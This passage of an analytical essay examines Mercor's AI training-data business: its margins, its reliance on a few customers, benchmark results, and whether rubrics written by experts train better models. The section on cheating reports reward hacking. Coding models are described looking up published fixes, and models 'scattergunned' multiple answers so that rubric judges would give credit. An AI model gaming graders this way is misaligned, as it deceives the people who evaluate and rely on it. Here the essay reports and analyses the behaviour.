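Coding is probably the easiest field to bring in-house, because software can produce many of the tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a project that started with 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub. An automated process kept changes that came with usable tests, had a language model write the installation instructions, and ran the tests before and after each fix. This produced 21,336 working tasks. Kourabi and Patel expect the laboratories to be running similar systems. Laboratories still have to look outside for private code, and the two believe demand is high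 enough that buyers are acquiring failed startups for their code repositories.

At a 33% margin, a laboratory that spends $100 million with Mercor could save at most $33 million by hiring the same experts directly at the same wages. It would have to pay for recruiting them, managing them and checking their work out of that saving. The founder of one environment company told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and controlling quality is. This weakens the case that Mercor's main advantage is its network of five million people. It also explains why a laboratory might be happy to leave the work to someone else.

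Mercor's margin forecast makes the choice less clear, because a higher margin on custom work gives its customers more reason to do that work themselves. At a margin of 56%, a laboratory could save at most $56 million on the same $100 million.

Suppliers have a more lasting cost advantage in ready-made datasets, because several laboratories share the expense. Foody says newer laboratories tend to buy these datasets. Laboratories with more money may prefer exclusive material that their competitors can't train on, but then one buyer bears the whole cost.

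When someone in the Sequoia audience asked what companies should build themselves, Foody said that Mercor has separate teams working exclusively for its most important customers. He also argued that the leading laboratories' behaviour shows the economies of scale in using a partner. They do buy a great deal from Mercor, whose run rate doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion in about four months while OpenAI was already building its own team. So in-house work hasn't yet reduced Mercor's total sales. But the laboratories were growing so fast that they could expand both in-house work and outside purchases, and a slowdown in their spending would better show which they value more.

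Laboratories could also keep buying from outside suppliers, but at low prices. Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies and is often a new supplier's first customer, according to Kourabi and Patel. They think Anthropic wants enough competing suppliers to turn some environments into a commodity and push down the price. Anthropic also requires most suppliers to use particular technical frameworks, which should make it easier to replace one supplier with another. Low prices seem a more likely threat to suppliers' profits than laboratories moving all the work in-house.

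### Changing needs and a few large customers

Suppliers must also keep up with what laboratories want. Mathematics tasks helped start the market, but one person told Barber and Denain that demand for them might be shrinking, and an environment founder found that training on them carried over poorly to other skills. Some suppliers now pay heating and air-conditioning firms for data, according to The Information's *Why Data Labeling Startups Are Paying HVAC Companies $150,000 For Data*.

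Such changes in laboratories' needs can leave a supplier with datasets nobody wants, which is a real danger for Mercor because it has invested heavily in ready-made ones. But they also give laboratories a good reason to use contractors rather than hire permanent staff, since a laboratory may need accountants this spring and air-conditioning engineers next spring. On balance, changing needs weaken the case for any particular product more than the case for buying from outside.

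Dependence on a few customers is the more serious problem for Mercor. Makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other AI products build on, together accounted for about 91% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to The Information. Mercor's top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with newer developers such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. In a related column, The Information pointed out the risk to Mercor if one of the big firms switched to a rival.

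Meta paused its work with Mercor after Mercor suffered a supply-chain attack in March 2026. In such an attack, hackers get in through software or services that a company relies on. According to 茄子, Meta had not resumed the work by late July. Five months before the attack, Peechu had written that Mercor had never lost an enterprise customer.

Mercor's run rate still passed $2 billion that June, so the company could grow without Meta. That is only modestly reassuring, because The Information doesn't name Meta among Mercor's top customers, and losing OpenAI or Anthropic could hurt far more.

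Mercor is responding by seeking other customers. It forecasts that AI startups and large companies will together bring it more revenue than foundation-model makers by 2028, and that the model makers' share of its revenue will fall below a third by 2030. Its fundraising material lists Ramp, Blue Owl and Citi as customers. Jai Das of Sapphire Ventures, which invested in the November round, told Riley that he too expects the buyers to change as open models become good enough for companies to build on.

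Customers other than model makers spent about $55 million in the first half of 2026, an annual rate of $110 million, while model makers spent about $559 million, an annual rate of $1.1 billion. Even if model makers' spending stopped growing, sales to everyone else would have to increase tenfold by 2028 for the forecast to come true. A fall in model makers' spending would also change the proportions.

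Foody argues that each side of the business helps the other, because laboratories want models that do valuable work and companies can show Mercor what that work looks like. That is plausible, but both sets of customers have secrets to protect, and companies may not want what Mercor learns from them to benefit a laboratory that sells to their competitors.

The Information reported that Mercor plans to open an Asian office in 2027. This raises a similar difficulty, because Chinese model developers compete with Mercor's largest American customers. Founders of two rivals, Micro1 and Scale AI, have criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients, according to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. Foody rejected the accusation that Mercor was helping those clients copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

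The critics stand to gain if American laboratories leave Mercor. If Mercor sells to Chinese developers, it would also not be the only supplier to do so, since Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge sells to Moonshot and Z.ai. But several laboratories left Scale merely because Meta might see what they were ordering. If OpenAI or Anthropic developed a similar worry about Mercor's Chinese customers, Mercor could lose its largest accounts.

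## Do expert-written rubrics and environments produce better models?

AI labs will keep paying for expert-written material only if it improves their models. As evidence that it does, Mercor points out that models score much higher on its benchmarks than they did a year ago, and that several open models improved after training on its tasks.

### What the benchmark scores show

Mercor's first benchmark tests written answers. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) describes an extended version with 400 cases, 100 each for investment bankers, management consultants, lawyers at large firms and primary-care doctors. An expert based each prompt on daily work and supplied the source documents. After a reviewer approved the prompt, the expert wrote a rubric, with about 15 criteria on average. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the answers one criterion at a time. OpenAI's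 GPT-5 came first, meeting 67.0% of the criteria on average over eight attempts per case. Bencheck and colleagues don't report how often Gemini's judgments matched those of human experts.

APEX-Agents, which has 480 tasks, has better evidence on this point because its judge agreed with experts on 98.5% of a sample. It was also much harder, and in January 2026 the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, met every criterion in only 24.0% of its attempts (its pass@1).

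Those scores are well out of date. In the latest results on Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads APEX-Agents with 84.2%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 82.4% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 80.1%. Argon leads the written-answer benchmark, now called APEX-1, with 81.1%.

The old and new APEX-Agents scores aren't directly comparable. In *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) cut the benchmark to 240 tasks, added missing information to the tasks and replaced the judge. They found that the clearer tasks raised scores overall, so some of the failures in January were partly the task writers' fault. Mercor has also sometimes ranked models by pass@1 and sometimes by the average share of criteria met.

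Even when a new model is really better, a leaderboard can't show why, because the model usually differs from the previous one in size, computing power, training methods and data. Vidgen and colleagues also published all 480 original tasks with their rubrics and correct answers, so a developer could have trained on the test. This is a less likely explanation for gains on the written-answer benchmark, because Mercor kept its 400 cases private.

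### Training on Mercor's tasks

Foody described a more direct test in the Sequoia Capital talk. GLM 4.7, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was trained on 1,800 Mercor tasks with about $500,000 of computing. Its score on corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6%. The computing cost about $280 per task. Some customers pay $2,000 for a legal task, and at that price the data would have cost about seven times as much as the computing.

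*Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model trained by Applied Compute took first place in corporate law on the APEX-Agents benchmark and rose from 17th to fourth overall. Applied Compute trains agents for businesses.

Before this training, GLM 4.7 ran code in only 19% of its attempts, often failed to open the right documents and sometimes kept repeating a broken command. Afterwards it ran code in 98% of attempts and needed an average of 43 steps instead of 72. Much of the gain may therefore come from learning to find and read files, which is useful in any office but has little to do with law. If so, cheaper tasks might have taught the same habits.

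An earlier run gives some evidence of more professional learning. In *Expert data drives model performance*, Foody, Vidgen and Robinson (2026) report on a version of GLM 4.6 that Applied Compute trained on 874 tasks. One test task asked whether a company's payments to shareholders complied with US tax law. The original model assumed that the payments matched the ownership stakes and wrote a polished memo approving them. The trained model read the relevant sections of the tax code, checked the sums and found that one shareholder had received too much. An expert would want to teach this sort of care, though this is a single example that Mercor chose.

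Mercor seems to have kept the test separate from the training material. Foody and his co-authors state that none of the 874 tasks, or the worlds they were set in, appeared in the benchmark. The February account of GLM 4.7 doesn't repeat this, but Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) makes the same claim about a set of 1,928 tasks that is probably the same collection. So the model is unlikely to have memorised the answers. But Mercor designed both the training tasks and the test, in the same format, so a high score partly reflects familiarity with Mercor's kind of task.

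The more serious weakness is that none of the three accounts includes a comparison run in which Mercor trains the same model for the same time on cheaper tasks or on tasks that another model wrote. The results show that training on Mercor's material is better than no further training, but they don't show that experts had to write the material.

In the September account, Mercor trained Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model from Alibaba, and raised its pass@1 on APEX-Agents from 16.11% to 27.29%. Mercor released the training script and the finished model, so outsiders can check the result. It also tested several changes to the training algorithm on a smaller Qwen model, and the best one added 3.9 points, while training as a whole added 10 to 12. Mercor concluded that the data mattered more than the algorithm, but this doesn't follow, because the larger gain came from the data, the algorithm and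 the computing together.

### Can models write the rubrics?

Researchers outside Mercor have run the missing kind of comparison, though on smaller models. For *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at Scale AI, a Mercor rival, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They used about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, the medical benchmark with rubrics written by doctors. The model made 16 attempts at each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini graded them. The researchers changed only the training method between versions of the model and tested each version on 1,000 other HealthBench prompts.

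| What the model learned from | Test score |
|---|---|
| Expert answers to imitate | 20.4% |
| An overall rating of each attempt from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| An overall rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Doctors' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics based on reference answers | 35.9% |

Rubrics worked better than overall ratings, which supports Mercor's view of what laboratories should buy. Who wrote them mattered less. Model-written rubrics beat the doctors' by 1.1 points, which is too small a lead to mean much but gives no sign that doctors wrote better ones. Good reference answers seemed to help, since the model-written rubrics were 3.9 points worse without them. An expert might therefore contribute as much by writing or approving one good answer and letting a model turn it into criteria as by writing the rubric.

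Foody could reasonably reply that the experiment doesn't show that the best available model could write useful rubrics for its own training. The model-written rubrics in the table came from OpenAI's o3-mini, which was far more capable than the model being trained, and he already accepts that a weaker model can learn from a stronger one without experts.

Much of the later work has the same limitation. In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used rubrics written by GPT-4o to train a model with only 3 billion parameters. GPT-4o wrote the criteria from five points of view, including those of a user, a subject expert and a teacher. Training on the combined rubrics beat training on the best single-viewpoint rubrics by 3.4 points on hard HealthBench prompts.

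In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) at Handshake AI, another of Mercor's rivals, also used a model instead of experts to draft, test and prune the criteria. A small Qwen model did 4.5% better on HealthBench after training on their rubrics than on those from the strongest competing automated method. *RubricArmor* (2026) reports that three models improved at general chat tasks after training on model-written rubrics. These experiments mostly compare automated methods with one another, so they don't show whether expert-written rubrics would have worked better.

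Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, found that stronger models judged answers much more accurately with human-written rubrics than with their own. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers and asked models to pick the better answer in each pair, first with rubrics the models had written themselves and then with human ones. Gemini 3 Pro chose correctly 60.4% of the time with its own rubrics and 82.5% with human ones (guessing would give 50%). The gap was between 22 and 28 points for all seven models compared. In further tests on two models, generating more rubrics or revising them barely helped.

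One prompt asked what 120,000 would yield in savings over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human rubric rewarded asking for the rate, while the model's rubric rewarded assuming 3% and calculating the result. Training on the model's rubric would therefore encourage a model to make things up. This supports Foody's claim that models are bad at deciding what to reward. But Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose pairs in which the worse answer looked impressive, which probably widened the gap between the human and model rubrics. They also tested how well the rubrics judged answers, not how well they trained models. Many of the prompts were everyday requests that don't need a banker or a surgeon to assess.

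The need for professional knowledge seems to depend on the job. *FinProBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared rubrics that a model wrote from the prompt alone with rubrics based on real documents from the same occupation. In 30 conventional finance jobs, the prompt-only rubrics scored almost the same as the document-based ones (89.2% against 90.7%), but in 27 more specialised jobs they scored much lower (78.0% against 99.1%).

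This is good news for people with specialised knowledge, but less clearly for Mercor. Wang and colleagues used a language model to extract professional standards from at least 20 existing documents per job. Banks and law firms own thousands of such documents, so they may be able to supply the knowledge without paying experts to write rubrics.

Experts still seem better at anticipating unusual cases. In *AdaRubric* (2026), five experts rated model-written rubrics between 4.1 and 4.3 out of 5, and expert-designed ones between 4.4 and 4.6. The model-written rubrics sometimes missed problems such as a website's limits on how often an agent can send requests. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports a similar weakness in medicine, where models captured the general aim but missed detailed clinical criteria.

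A sensible compromise is to have models draft the rubrics and experts revise them. For *Xpertbench* (2026), a ByteDance benchmark, a model drafted each rubric from an expert's reference answer. Experts then revised the criteria and set their weights, and another expert reviewed the result. This uses experts where they seem most useful and reduces the hours that a company like Mercor can bill for.

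### Cheating and faulty software

A rubric can also do harm if a model learns to exploit it. Reward hacking was the main quality concern among the people Barber and Denain interviewed. For example, a coding model may search for a published solution or look at a later version of the code that already contains the fix. One researcher also complained that many suppliers use AI to hastily build website copies that are too buggy for training.

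Mercor tries to address this by testing each task before selling it. Foody says the company runs ten attempts, scores them all, and has a mix of AI systems and people check that the scores make sense. This should catch common problems but can miss rare ones. If a model cheats in 3% of attempts, there is a 74% chance that it won't cheat in any of the ten. Training involves many more attempts and will reinforce the cheat whenever it raises the score.

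In July 2026 Mercor discovered a problem of this kind in its own benchmark. Models were raising their scores by giving several answers to questions that had only one correct answer, which Bennett and colleagues call "scattergunning". The rubrics checked only whether the right answer was present, so adding wrong ones did not lower the score, even when the judge applied the criteria accurately.

Bennett and colleagues told models not to hedge and introduced a judge that gives hedged answers no credit. Some older models' pass@1 scores fell by more than 20% compared with the previous grading. The new judge, a version of DeepSeek V4 Flash with tuned instructions, was more accurate than the average of three independent human graders. This counts against Foody's broader claim that only humans can measure the best models in most fields. People may still be needed to set the criteria, but a cheap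 model can apply them to the work of a much stronger one.

The discovery also casts some doubt on the GLM 4.7 result. After training, the model's final answers roughly tripled in length, from 631 tokens to 1,956. Foody and colleagues considered this a moderate increase and noted that the original model often replied briefly that it couldn't find the files. But the benchmark didn't yet penalise hedging, so hedging may explain part of the gain. Mercor could find out by grading the old answers with the new judge.

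Mercor also reported faults in its own software. Its presentation tool returned nothing even when a command had worked, its PDF reader scrambled tables, and some programming packages that agents needed were missing. Fixing these and adding a few aids raised an untrained Qwen model's average score from 22.74% to 28.69%, about as much as one pass through the training tasks would have. If a leading seller had such problems, the complaint about buggy environments probably applies to much of the industry.

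### Do the skills carry over?

Another objection is that training models one skill at a time shows how poorly they generalise. A person who learns to use spreadsheets at a bank can use them at a hospital without thousands of new graded exercises. If models need separate tasks for each job, an enormous number of tasks must still be written. Mercor estimates from its incomplete map of benchmarks that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks that benchmarks cover little or not at all.

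The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave a more hopeful account in a 2025 review, which Barber and Denain quote. He wrote that models trained on a wide range of checkable tasks develop strategies that look like reasoning. On this view, a laboratory buys many kinds of task so that the model learns methods useful for all of them.

The evidence from Mercor's training runs is mixed. Foody said at Sequoia that GLM 4.7 had "generalized incredibly well" to APEX-v1 and GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, but the written account gives no figures for either. It does report results on two academic tests, a 0.4-point gain on GPQA and a 1.3-point drop on Humanity's Last Exam, both within the margin of error.

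The September run offers better evidence. Mercor tested its trained Qwen models in OpenCode, a different agent program where they had only code and file tools, without the separate document, mail and chat tools they had used in training. Most of the improvement remained. The smaller model kept more of it, partly because it had come to rely mainly on running code during training. Both models also improved on Terminal-Bench, a set of technical tasks done by typing commands, but not on the academic tests. The training seems to have taught the models habits for working with files and software that carried over to other computer work, without improving their knowledge or reasoning more broadly.

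Mercor has also written new tasks for existing public benchmarks, and models often do worse on the extended versions. Claude Opus 5.5 falls from 88.3% on the original GDPval to 75.8% on Mercor's version, and from 83.5% to 47.5% on Terminal-Bench. Laboratories may have trained too narrowly for the public tests, or Mercor's tasks may be harder. Their relative difficulty clearly varies by benchmark, because several models score higher on Mercor's version of Humanity's Last Exam than on the original.

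A cleaner test would be to train a model only on Mercor's law tasks and then try it on banking and consulting. Mercor already has the tasks, the training script and a benchmark covering all three professions.
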